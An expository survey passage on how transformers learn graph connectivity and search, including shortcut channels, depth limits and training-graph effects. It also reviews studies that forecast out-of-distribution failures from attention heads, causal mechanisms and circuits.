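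## Graph connectivity in transformers

The reachability shortcut that He and colleagues found has a formula that indicates which edge weights should make the network fail. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly analyse transformers that decide which nodes of a graph are connected. They show that the transformers' weights can combine a correct method based on paths with a shortcut based on degrees, and use this to work out which training graphs favour the correct method.

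Unlike a message-passing network, a transformer lets every node receive information from every other node in each layer. It computes an attention score for each pair of nodes from their states, then gives each node a sum of the other nodes' states weighted by these scores. The graph's edges affect this computation only as part of the input.

### Two chains and two cliques

The input is the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per node and a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. Ye and colleagues also put 1s on the diagonal, as if each node had an edge to itself. The output is a table of the same size, which should have a positive number exactly where a path joins the row's node to the column's node. The output for a graph counts as correct only if it is correct for every pair of nodes.

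Two-layer transformers trained on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 20 nodes and p = 0.08 were almost always entirely correct on new graphs of the same kind. But when the 20 nodes formed two separate chains of ten, or two separate cliques of ten, the networks got almost no graphs right. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers helped.

Each network has separate input weights for each of the 20 node positions and can't run on a graph of another size, so these tests change the graphs' structure instead. The chains have an average degree of 1.8, close to the training graphs' 1.5, so an unfamiliar average degree is unlikely to explain the failure on chains. Every node in the cliques has degree 9, which almost never occurs in training, so their d-patterns are largely new.

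The chain and clique graphs each consist of two large separate components (connected pieces of the graph). In the random graphs, about four of the 20 nodes have no edges, and most of the others often belong to a single component. Two nodes with several edges each are then very likely to be connected, so their degrees predict the answer well.

### How far L layers can reach

To find out whether two layers are enough for the task, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified network called the Disentangled Transformer, which keeps attention but leaves out the other trained parts of each layer. A standard transformer adds each layer's output to the previous state, but this one appends it, which makes it easier to trace where information came from.

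Let A be the adjacency matrix with 1s on the diagonal. Entry (i, j) of Aᵏ is the number of k-step walks from i to j, where a step may stay at the same node, so it is positive exactly when i and j are at most k edges apart. Each node starts with its row of the identity matrix I, which identifies it, and its row of A, which lists its neighbours.

If all the weight matrices are identity matrices, the attention scores in the first layer are I + A², so each node attends to all nodes within two edges. It copies their rows of A, so its state now covers all nodes within three edges.

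The second layer does the same with these larger neighbourhoods. In a chain of ten nodes, after the first layer, node 1's state covers nodes 1 to 4 and node 7's covers nodes 4 to 10. The two overlap at node 4, so node 1 attends to node 7 and copies its state, which includes node 10. Each layer triples the range, so L layers can connect all pairs up to 3ᴸ edges apart. Two layers are enough to cover nine edges, whereas a message-passing network needs nine.

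The ends of the test chains are nine edges apart, and two layers are enough to handle that distance. The failure on chains does not come from a limit on what the simplified architecture can compute.

Ye and colleagues also prove that L layers can't do better than this if the weights are non-negative. Every such network makes a mistake on some graph with diameter 3ᴸ + 1, so its capacity is exactly 3ᴸ.

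If a network never gives a positive attention score to two nodes in separate components, on any graph, its range can at most triple in each layer. A network with L layers therefore misses every connected pair more than 3ᴸ edges apart.

Any other network gives such a score on at least one graph, and a few nodes and edges are enough to produce it. Ye and colleagues rebuild that piece and place a separate chain of 3ᴸ + 1 edges next to it. Nothing in the network is negative, so nothing can cancel the false connection. The chain only gives the graph the required diameter, and the network would make the same mistake without it. A network can therefore have two unrelated faults, missing pairs that are far apart and connecting pairs with no path between them.

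The proof needs graphs with at least 9 nodes for one layer, 23 for two and 65 for three. Most of the experiments used 8, 20 and 64 nodes, so they fall just outside the theorem. The proof's minimum sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary.

### The matrix part and the degree part

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so renumbering them should only renumber the answers. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer has this symmetry and the weights are non-negative, each weight matrix divides into square blocks. Each block has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. For a one-layer network on eight nodes, this reduces 256 weights to 8 numbers.

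Every block is then a combination of the identity matrix I and the matrix J, whose entries are all 1. The identity part, which Ye and colleagues call the algorithmic channel, multiplies adjacency matrices as described above. The J part, which they call the heuristic channel, gives a pair of nodes an attention score equal to the product of their row sums in A, where a node's row sum is its degree plus one. This score depends only on the two nodes' degrees, not on whether an edge or path connects them.

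The failure already appears in a graph of two separate triangles. Suppose a one-layer network compares only the nodes' rows of A, with weight a on the matrix part and weight b on the degree part. Every node has two neighbours, so its row sum is 3. The table gives the scores for two different nodes.

| | Same triangle | Different triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score from the matrix part | 3a | 0 |
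| Attention score from the degree part | 9b | 9b |
| Final output | 1 + 2a + 6b | 6b |

The 1 in the last row comes from the direct edge. If b is 0, the network gets both triangles right, but any positive b produces a positive output for two nodes in different triangles. With two cliques of ten, a false connection has an output of 55b, while the matrix part adds only 5.5a to a true one. Larger cliques therefore strengthen false connections.

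Conversely, Ye and colleagues prove that a network with non-negative weights cannot have an active degree part if it is symmetric under renumbering of the nodes and labels all pairs of nodes up to 3ᴸ edges apart, and no others, as connected. Their proof does not explain why training would produce a degree part at all.

### How training graphs strengthen the degree part

A one-layer network has a capacity of 3, so in a single row of eight nodes, the matrix part can't connect the 10 of 28 pairs that are more than three edges apart. The degree part raises the output for all 28 pairs, all of which are connected, so on this graph the shortcut only helps. If the eight nodes form two rows of four, the matrix part can find every connected pair, but the degree part adds false connections for the 16 pairs with one node in each row.

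Training adds up these effects over all graphs. Let φ be the probability the network gives to a pair being connected, and D the amount by which a slightly stronger degree part would raise the pair's output. With the loss function in the proof, an unconnected pair pushes the degree part down in proportion to D, and a connected pair pushes it up in proportion to

D · (1 − φ)/φ.

The fraction is about 0.01 when φ is 0.99, 1 when φ is 0.5, and 99 when φ is 0.01. A connected pair therefore has a very large effect on the degree part if the network misses it, and hardly any if the network already recognises it.

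Early in training the network misses most connected pairs, so both parts grow. In a one-layer network trained on eight-node graphs with p = 0.2, this phase lasted about 200 of the 10,000 steps. The matrix part then accounts for the pairs within capacity, so their upward push fades, while unconnected pairs keep pushing the degree part down. Only the degree part can raise the output for pairs beyond capacity, so these pairs keep pushing the degree part up for as long as the network misses them.

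The theorem about graphs beyond capacity covers only connected graphs, but hardly any of the 20-node training graphs are connected, since about four nodes in each have no edges. The formula suggests that disconnected graphs can have the same effect. A row of five nodes next to a row of three has one pair four edges apart, which the model misses, and 15 unconnected pairs. If D is similar for all of these pairs and φ is 0.01 for the missed pair, its upward push of 99 outweighs the downward push of 15. A few distant pairs could therefore sustain the shortcut.

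In the other direction, Ye and colleagues prove that the degree part disappears if the downward push exceeds the upward push at the point where training settles. This condition depends on the trained network's outputs, so a researcher can't check it from the training graphs alone. The theory also doesn't specify how many beyond-capacity graphs a network can tolerate.

Removing the degree part doesn't guarantee correct answers either. The paper includes a corollary that such a network reaches its full capacity, but the lemma behind it shows only that the network predicts no connection between nodes more than 3ᴸ edges apart. For example, a network with zero weights in both parts would have no degree part but would recognise only direct neighbours.

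### Tests of the capacity and the training graphs

Ye and colleagues measured accuracy for connected pairs at each distance. A simplified two-layer network, trained on graphs with 24 nodes (20 according to the appendix), was at least 99 per cent accurate up to a distance of 9 and unreliable beyond it. With three layers and 64-node graphs, the limit was 27. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9. These experiments allowed negative weights, so the limit seems to apply beyond the cases the proof covers.

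This test can't detect false connections, because a network that labelled every pair as connected would score 100 per cent at every distance. This is why a network can be reliable up to nine edges on this test and still fail on two chains whose longest distance is nine.

The next experiment limited the diameter of the training graphs. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer networks on eight-node graphs and tested them on pairs of chains. They give the chains' size as 2 or 3, probably measured in edges, since two chains with three edges each use all eight nodes.

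| Largest diameter in training | Shorter chains | Longer chains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | learned | failed |
| 3, equal to the capacity | learned | learned |
| 4 | struggled | struggled |

The results also varied with the edge probability, but a limit of 3 worked best overall. With that limit, the matrix part was dominant for edge probabilities between 0.1 and 0.32.

A diameter limit of 4 fails as the theory predicts, because some training graphs exceed the network's capacity and strengthen the degree part. A limit of 2 fails for a different reason, which the weights help to explain. The attention scores of the matrix part combine I, A and A², and copying other nodes' rows of A raises each power by one. I and A are therefore enough to connect nodes two edges apart, and the network needs A² only for nodes three edges apart. Training graphs with a diameter of at most 2 never require a large weight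 on A². As with the edge counters trained on regular graphs of one degree, the training data don't determine a weight that the network needs on other graphs.

Ye and colleagues measured each part's share of the squared size of the weights. When they trained a one-layer network only on graphs within capacity, the matrix part's share rose to nearly 100 per cent. They then added graphs beyond capacity to the training data in different proportions. The networks still got the pairs of chains right as long as the matrix part's share was above roughly 90 per cent.

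By the strict rule that any positive output means "connected", even a tiny degree part should cause errors. A cut-off above zero allows some tolerance, which can be calculated for the one-layer network with weights a and b. In two rows of four nodes, the true connection with the lowest output is between the two ends of a row, at (a + 14b)/8. The false connection with the highest output is between middle nodes of different rows, at 33b/8. A cut-off can separate them only if a is more than 19 times b, which means a share of about 93 per cent for the matrix part. The close match with the experiment may be partly luck, since trained networks also use the weights that this calculation sets to zero, but the calculation shows that a limit near 90 per cent is plausible.

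The last test used the standard two-layer transformers that had failed on chains. Each network trained on a billion random graphs, using each graph once. When the training graphs were limited to a diameter of at most 9, these transformers succeeded on the two chains of ten nodes and did better on the two cliques. Cliques have a diameter of 1, so the error on them has nothing to do with long paths. The improvement on cliques is therefore useful evidence, as one would expect it if the limit works by weakening the degree part.

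### What the theory forecast

Ye and colleagues first observed the failures on chains and cliques, then developed the theory to explain them. The benefit of limiting the training diameter and the harm from exceeding capacity both followed from the theory. They found the tolerance of about 10 per cent by experiment. The harm from a limit below capacity also looks like a finding they explained afterwards, since the theorems concern which part of the weights grows, not whether the matrix part reaches its full range. The paper doesn't record any predictions made before the tests, so the main evidence for which results were forecasts is the order of the argument.

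Ye and colleagues report that networks with more layers also failed, which seems to contradict the theory. A three-layer network has a capacity of 27, and a graph with 20 nodes can't have a diameter above 19. All the original training graphs are therefore within that capacity, and nothing in them should sustain the degree part. Under the theory, adding a third layer should fix the problem.

Ye and colleagues give no scores for these deeper networks, so the cause is hard to identify. Graphs with 20 nodes are too small to reach the three-layer capacity, and the one-layer experiment showed that training below capacity can do harm. In that experiment, however, the harm appeared at a distance longer than any in training, whereas random 20-node graphs sometimes contain nodes nine edges apart. They do conclude that adding depth alone doesn't lead a network to learn the algorithm.

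The proofs also assume non-negative weights, layers that respect renumbering, a particular loss function and unlimited training graphs. The renumbering assumption has direct support, because simplified networks with one, two and three layers came close to the two-part form without any constraint. The diameter limit also worked on standard transformers, which suggests that the explanation doesn't depend on the simplified architecture, but Ye and colleagues did not split the standard networks' weights into the two parts.

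These forecasts are about how a training set affects the networks trained on it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues try to forecast differences between many networks trained on the same data. The two-part form would also allow a forecast for one finished network. The few numbers in that form determine the network's output on any graph with the right number of nodes, so a researcher could list the false connections before running the network. The same numbers also define a network for 1,000 nodes, so a forecast at that size would test size generalization. Ye and colleagues don't report trying either forecast.

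### Growing sets of reachable nodes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) examined trained networks and found a similar mechanism. Their transformers received a list of a directed graph's one-way edges in random order, followed by a start node and a goal node, and had to give the next node on a path to the goal. For example, if the edges are 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 4→1, the start is 8 and the goal is 6, the answer is 3. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, which is roughly how many steps the network must search to tell the right branch from the others.

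The training graphs also made a large difference here. In ordinary random graphs the lookahead is usually 1 or 2. A six-layer transformer trained on such graphs, with up to 41 nodes, was 93 per cent accurate at a lookahead of 4 and 26 per cent accurate at 5. Saparov and colleagues also built a balanced training set, in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and simple clues such as a node's degree helped little. A network trained on this set was at least 96 per cent accurate at every lookahead.

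To extract the computation for one input, the method first runs the network and records all its attention weights. It then changes each weight in the last layer, to zero or to a large value, and keeps a link if changing its weight lowers the network's score for its answer. In the earlier layers, it keeps links that affect either the answer or the links kept in the last layer. To find what information each link depends on, it replaces a node's name or blanks out a position in the input. Finally, it works forward from the input and keeps a link only if the information it depends on has arrived through earlier links and its own result leads on to the answer.

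The extracted computations suggest that each node's state holds a set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, a node copies the set of another node at the edge of its own set. If node 1's set contains node 3, and node 3's set contains node 5, node 1 can add node 5. The range can double in each layer, compared with tripling in the construction by Ye and colleagues. In some networks, each node's state instead holds the nodes that can reach it, and the search runs backwards from the goal. In one such network, nodes on the path copied from one step back in the first two layers, two steps back in the third and four steps back in the fourth.

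Saparov and colleagues count an input as explained if an unbroken series of these merges carries every node on the path through to the output. In the network trained on the full balanced set, 92 to 99 per cent of inputs were explained, depending on the lookahead. In an untrained network, at most 5 per cent were, so the method doesn't find the pattern in every network.

However, even when the method found the algorithm, the network's answer wasn't necessarily right. Another network was trained only on lookaheads up to 12. The table compares its accuracy with the share of inputs for which the method found the algorithm. The two were measured on separate samples of graphs.

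| Lookahead | Correct answers (%) | Algorithm found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 99 |
| 14 | 96 | 97 |
| 15 | 84 | 95 |
| 16 | 67 | 92 |
| 17 | 53 | 87 |
| 19 | 50 | 84 |

At the longest lookaheads, the graphs have room for only two long branches, so guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy. Predicting success wherever the method found the algorithm would have been wrong on many of these inputs. The merges may be present but too weak to determine the answer, or another part of the network may override them.

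Saparov and colleagues attribute the failure to merges that don't use the largest available sets. The network has more layers than its training graphs require, so it can solve them with small merges and never has to learn the most efficient ones. This resembles the one-layer network of Ye and colleagues that trained below its capacity. But at a lookahead of 19, 78 per cent of the merges in this network were as large as possible, compared with 86 per cent in the network trained on the full range, which was still 98 per cent accurate. This measure alone would have been a poor way to predict which network would fail.

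### Larger graphs that networks fail to learn

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on many different maximum graph sizes, up to about 50 nodes, with 14 random starting points for each size. They counted a network as having learned the task if it reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training data. As the maximum size grew, the share of networks that had learned the task after 236 million examples fell almost to zero.

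Each network trained on graphs up to the same maximum size as its test graphs, so in most of these failures the network did not learn its training data, much as in He and colleagues' depth-first search result. These failures mainly show that gradient descent has trouble finding the algorithm on larger graphs. The networks that failed on chains, by contrast, were nearly perfect on graphs like those in training.

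On graphs of up to 31 nodes, Saparov and colleagues found no clear relation between a network's number of parameters, which ranged from 0.9 million to 60.4 million, and the amount of training it needed to learn the task. Letting the network write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but it still became harder as graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues suggest that future transformers will not learn to search with standard training, though they acknowledge that much larger models might. Their experiments used models with at most 60.4 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about models thousands of times that size.

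*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) found that connectivity was easier for transformers to learn on graphs with more nodes. Each transformer was trained on questions of the form "is there a path from u to v?" about a single fixed directed graph, then tested on held-out pairs from the same graph. The networks learned two-dimensional grids almost perfectly. On graphs made of ten separate chains, accuracy was about 60 per cent with 50 nodes, 80 per cent with 100 and close to 100 per cent with 200 or more. At least two thirds of the test pairs had no path, so always answering "no" would have scored higher than 60 per cent.

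Roy and Saparov suggest that grids are easier because their nodes have simple coordinates, where node v is reachable from node u exactly when none of v's coordinates is smaller than u's. Two such coordinates are also enough for separate chains, although Roy and Saparov say that these have no simple coordinates. For example, A→B→C can have the positions (1, 11), (2, 12) and (3, 13), and D→E→F the positions (11, 1), (12, 2) and (13, 3). Moving from a node in one chain to a node in the other always raises one coordinate and lowers the other, so neither node is reachable from the other. The same method works for any number of chains. Their other explanation, the amount of training data, fits the results better. Ten chains of five nodes contain 100 connected pairs, while ten chains of 20 nodes contain 1,900.

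## Forecasts of unseen behaviour from a model's internals

Two networks trained on the same data may follow different rules, and forecasts based on the training set, like those of Ye and colleagues, can't tell them apart. To predict which rule a particular network follows, researchers have to look inside it. The most direct tests of such predictions use bracket strings, English sentences, arithmetic and pictures. None uses a graph task, so their relevance to graph networks depends on whether the methods also work on those networks.

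### Attention that tracks nesting

Li and colleagues wanted to know which of their 270 bracket-classifying transformers would follow the nesting rule on strings where the nesting and counting rules give different answers. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Each combination of settings had 15 networks, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training strings. Changing only the starting weights or only the order could move a network's accuracy on strings where the rules differ by more than 90 points.

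Each attention head computes its own set of attention scores. These networks output their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues recorded how each head distributed its attention from that marker across the brackets.

A string violates the nesting rule at any position where there have been more closing brackets than opening ones. In "()))", this happens at the third and fourth positions. A head tracks the violations if some threshold separates its attention to the violating positions from its attention to the rest. If its attention weights on the four brackets are 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.4, any threshold between 0.05 and 0.3 separates the two groups. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks the violations on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. The counting rule uses only the total numbers of opening and closing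 brackets, so a network that follows it has no obvious use for such a head.

The forecast was that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. That rule rejects all of the unfamiliar strings, while the counting rule rejects none. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the strings. But 32 per cent of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, so the forecast missed them. Nearly uniform attention can also be enough to check nesting, and it does not show up as a hierarchical head.

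The cut-off is lenient. Only 28 of the 270 networks rejected at least 90 per cent of the unfamiliar strings, and only three rejected all of them. The forecast therefore predicts whether a network is closer to nesting than to counting, but not which strings it will get wrong.

### What the heads add to the training settings

Depth and weight decay also predict which rule a network learns. For instance, one-layer networks never learned nesting and had no hierarchical heads. Li and colleagues therefore compared three forecasts on held-out networks. Each score in the table is the probability that the forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5.

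| Forecast based on | Random held-out networks | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On random held-out networks, forecasts based on the training settings alone were better than forecasts based on examining the heads. In the second column, the forecasts based on the heads were better, but the settings could do little to distinguish the networks there. All the networks in a held-out group have the same depth and weight decay, so the only setting that varies is the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule.

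The result of 0.73 shows that the heads contain information about a network's rule that the settings lack, and that researchers can get this information from familiar strings alone. But it is too low for a confident forecast about one network. The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads without using the idea of nesting, so the forecast's success is only weak evidence that the researchers had understood how the networks work.

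A second experiment gave all 79 networks the same settings, so differences in settings could not affect the results. The networks turned English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The cat that can swim will sleep" becomes "Will the cat that can swim sleep?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the cat that swim will sleep?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the one in the main clause, so both rules fitted them perfectly.

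Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. They found at least one in 59 of the 79 networks. Of those 59, 76 per cent followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85 per cent of all the networks that followed the rule had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks followed the rule, so finding the head raised the probability only from 67 to 76 per cent. Forecasting that only the networks with such a head would follow the rule would have been right for about 57 networks, against 53 for forecasting that all of them would.

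The gain may be small because a head that attends to the first auxiliary looks the same on the training sentences as one that attends to the main auxiliary. Some of the 59 networks may therefore have had the wrong kind of head.

### Removing the predictive heads

Li and colleagues also tested whether the bracket networks use the attention patterns that predict their behaviour. Almost all hierarchical heads are one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violating positions. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket is at a violating position, and otherwise attend more to the remaining positions.

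The ablation made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar strings in networks with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if those heads help to check nesting, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching heads were associated with the nesting rule about as strongly as the violation-detecting heads, yet they seemed to interfere with it. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

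This result has limited bearing on advance forecasts because it groups the heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, while the forecast used their behaviour on familiar ones. When Li and colleagues grouped the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower accuracy for both types. The two groupings differ partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on the unfamiliar strings.

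The question-forming networks are a clearer case of prediction without a causal role. Ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. More surprisingly, removing a predictive pattern improved the behaviour with brackets, but Li and colleagues present this only as proof that such cases exist.

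The ablations also show that a test on familiar data can reveal little about unfamiliar data. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but often had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate for the damage on familiar strings but are unreliable on others. If graph networks have similar backups, a component could look unimportant when ablated on small graphs even though the network depends on it on large ones.

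Some networks followed neither of the two expected rules, counting and nesting. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, where it would be right only 75 per cent of the time. Any forecast that chose between counting and nesting would have been wrong about these 18 networks.

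Li and colleagues think the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that these networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay followed the counting rule instead, so weight decay made behaviour easier to forecast, much as the penalty made the circuits He and colleagues studied easier to read. Weight decay also made three-layer networks more likely to count, so it didn't always lead to the intended rule.

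### Checking the mechanism on each input

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predict whether a language model will answer a particular question correctly. Most of their experiments use a single eight-billion-parameter model rather than a population of networks.

In one of the five tasks, the prompt names two people and repeats one of the names, and the model has to give the other. If Ann and Ben are at a shop and Ben gives someone a book, the answer is Ann. Earlier research had found that language models solve this by computing whether the unrepeated name came first or second. To find where a model stores this value, researchers copy part of its internal state from one prompt into another. Suppose they copy from the prompt about Ann and Ben into one about Carl and Dora, where the answer is Dora.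 If the copied part contains the value "first", the model should now answer Carl.

Huang and colleagues use the same operation to predict errors, a method they call counterfactual simulation. They copy the stored value from a new prompt into several prompts that the model answers correctly, and check whether the answers change as the mechanism implies. If they consistently do, this suggests that the model is using its usual mechanism on the new prompt, and the researchers infer that its answer is probably right. Their second method, value probing, trains a simple classifier to read the stored value from familiar prompts, then uses the classifier's confidence on a new prompt to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

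They compared these methods with the model's confidence in its own answer and with probes that learn to predict correctness from the model's internal state. Half the answers in each test set were wrong, so random guessing would again score 0.5. The table shows how the best version of each method scored on familiar prompts and then on altered ones. The probe in the table reads the state at the prompt's last token (a word or part of a word).

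| Task and alteration | Model's confidence | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (different currency) | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Which name is not repeated? (Chinese names) | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions (misleading extra option) | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Pretending not to know Harry Potter (reworded prompt) | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

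The probe beat counterfactual simulation in three of these four tasks on familiar prompts, but did worse in all four on altered prompts. Counterfactual simulation ranked first in eight of the study's ten alterations, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Value probing was usually less accurate than counterfactual simulation.

On a fifth task, naming the country a city is in, confidence was a worse predictor when the model was less accurate. The prompts included example cities from a single country. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.93. When they came from Suriname, the model was right only 72 per cent of the time, and confidence fell to 0.74 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

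A feature can have a causal role without being predictive, however. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. The method also requires a prior account of the mechanism. It gained little on multiple-choice questions, where researchers know how the model selects an option but not how it works out the answer.

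Counterfactual simulation also runs the model on the new prompt before making a prediction, so it can flag an unreliable answer but can't list in advance the inputs on which the model will fail. Li and colleagues' forecasts are stricter in this respect because they use only familiar strings.

### Later studies of circuits as predictors

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words. The median model solved 87 per cent in digits, 36 per cent in English words and 7 per cent in Italian words. The researchers found the 1 per cent of each model's units that contributed most to its answers in digits, then measured how strongly those units contributed to each answer in words.

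The answer was almost always wrong when the contribution was low, and more likely to be right, but still uncertain, when it was high. De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. This is partly because most answers in words were wrong, but the relationship persisted in one model when they used sets of problems with the same share of correct answers in every format. In that model, a simple measure of its uncertainty about the next token predicted correctness about as well as the circuit did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian.

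Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) come closer to an advance forecast in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, because their score uses no data from the test domain. They trained image classifiers on three styles of picture, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested them on a fourth, such as sketches. A network scores high if, for example, it uses similar circuits for dogs in all the training styles and different circuits for dogs and horses.

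Across 48 networks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unseen style, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on held-out pictures in the training styles. The theoretical guarantee for the ranking assumes that networks with higher accuracy also have higher circuit scores, an assumption that Banerjee and colleagues check by experiment but do not prove. The 48 networks cover four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularization, with one network per combination. The study therefore doesn't show whether the score can distinguish networks that differ only in their random seed, as the attention heads of the bracket networks did to some extent.

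*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit. The margin between this circuit's possible answers ranks the original model's errors with a median score of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for an equally small circuit from the model before the extra training. The original model's own margin would score perfectly, because it determines which answers count as errors. The circuit is therefore a useful compact stand-in for the model, but it doesn't predict errors better than running the model itself.

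Two other studies concern longer inputs, the nearest equivalent to larger graphs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, reports that models generalize better to longer inputs if they use a consistent circuit across the parts of a task. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes a case like the bracket networks, in which a forecaster would have to establish which of two learned methods determines the output.

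The closest study to a graph task is *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), in which transformers that repeatedly apply the same layers follow chains of links in a knowledge graph. On extremely long chains, repeated updates degrade the states that later steps need, and the networks don't reliably repair them. This explanation is qualitative, and the researchers gave it after observing the failures. No study appears to have forecast a single graph network's failures and then tested the forecast.

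### Does a forecast need the true mechanism?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict how it will behave. Their best evidence is the probe at the last token, which did well on familiar prompts and badly on altered ones. A feature the model doesn't use can still correlate with correct answers because of something all the familiar prompts share, but that correlation need not hold when the prompts change.

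Li and colleagues reply that the mechanism can change too. A quarter of the sign-matching heads reversed their preference on unfamiliar strings, and the effects of ablation on familiar strings did little to predict its effects on unfamiliar ones. A correlation measured across many networks can still predict the outcome, even when nobody knows what each part will do. They compare this with genetics, where researchers linked red hair to people's response to painkillers through correlations rather than by editing genes.

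One answer to Li and colleagues is that their objection applies mainly to ablation. A formula for what a component computes, like the one He and colleagues found for the reachability shortcut, applies to any input. *Certified Circuits* (2026) examines the related question of whether a search finds the same circuit when the data change.

But formulas like this exist only for very sparse networks, while researchers can measure correlations in networks that are too complicated to read. A correlate is enough for a forecast if the new network comes from the same population as the networks used to measure the correlation. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 for networks with unseen settings suggests how quickly a correlate can become less predictive outside that population.

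The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues rank networks by the rule they follow, while Huang and colleagues rank one model's answers by how likely they are to be right. A head can help with the first ranking without helping with the second.

### Applying the methods to one graph network

A researcher with a single trained graph network cannot measure how internal features correlate with failure, because that requires many networks. She could train a few hundred similar networks, run them on large graphs and look for internal features that distinguish the ones that fail. This is practical for small networks, but it requires running hundreds of networks on large graphs instead of just hers, so it would make sense only if she could reuse the result for many later networks. She would also learn only whether her network is likely to fail, not on which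 graphs.

Counterfactual simulation needs only a single network and some small graphs that it handles correctly. If the network computes shortest paths, a researcher could take the state of a node at distance 7 from the source in a large graph and copy it into a node of a small graph. The second node would need a neighbour that can be reached only through it, along an edge of weight 2. If the network then gives the neighbour's distance as 9, the copied state represents distance in the usual way. Any other value would be a warning that it may not. This test could detect the kind of problem that Mirjanić and colleagues found with long distances, but only after the researcher had run the network on the large graph.

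The method would miss errors from a wrong rule that the network applies consistently. On the four-node graph with doubled weights, the reachability network of He and colleagues should classify c as unreachable if h equals the distance. If a researcher copied c's state into a node of another graph, the network would classify that node as unreachable too. Because the mechanism would be behaving consistently, the method would predict that the answer for c is right, although c is reachable. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected value to come from the input instead of from the model's answer. That would reveal the error, but only because the researcher would already know the right answer.

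Comparing circuits across several kinds of small graphs, as Banerjee and colleagues do across styles of picture, has the same weakness. It could expose a network that uses different connections on trees and on dense graphs, but the reachability network would probably use the same circuit on both and get a good score. Predicting its errors requires working out what the circuit computes and comparing that with the task. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which units two kinds of problem share but not what those units compute.

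## What an advance forecast would have to beat

A forecast that a network will fail on larger graphs can come true without showing that anyone understood the network. If most networks of its kind fail, someone who has never looked inside one can forecast failure every time and usually be right. A forecast is a fair test of interpretability only if it could easily have been wrong and does better than forecasts that take less work.

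### Four grades of forecast

A forecast can state whether a network will fail, at what graph size, on which graphs, or what wrong output it will give. Suppose a researcher examines a shortest-path network and finds that it computes eight exact steps of Bellman–Ford. The table gives her forecasts for square grids with the source in a corner and a weight of 1 on every edge.

| What she forecasts | Her forecast |
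|---|---|
| Whether it fails | It makes errors on some grid with at most 400 nodes |
| At what size | It is fully correct on the 5 × 5 grid and makes its first errors on the 6 × 6 grid |
| On which graphs | It fails on the 36-node grid but not on a star with 1,000 nodes |
| With which wrong output | On the 6 × 6 grid, the three nodes farthest from the source keep the number that stands for infinity |

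A lucky guess could easily produce the first forecast but is very unlikely to produce the last. The grades of forecast also need to be scored differently. The last should be scored only on the three nodes the network gets wrong, because forecasting the correct distance for every node would already match the network's output on the other 33.

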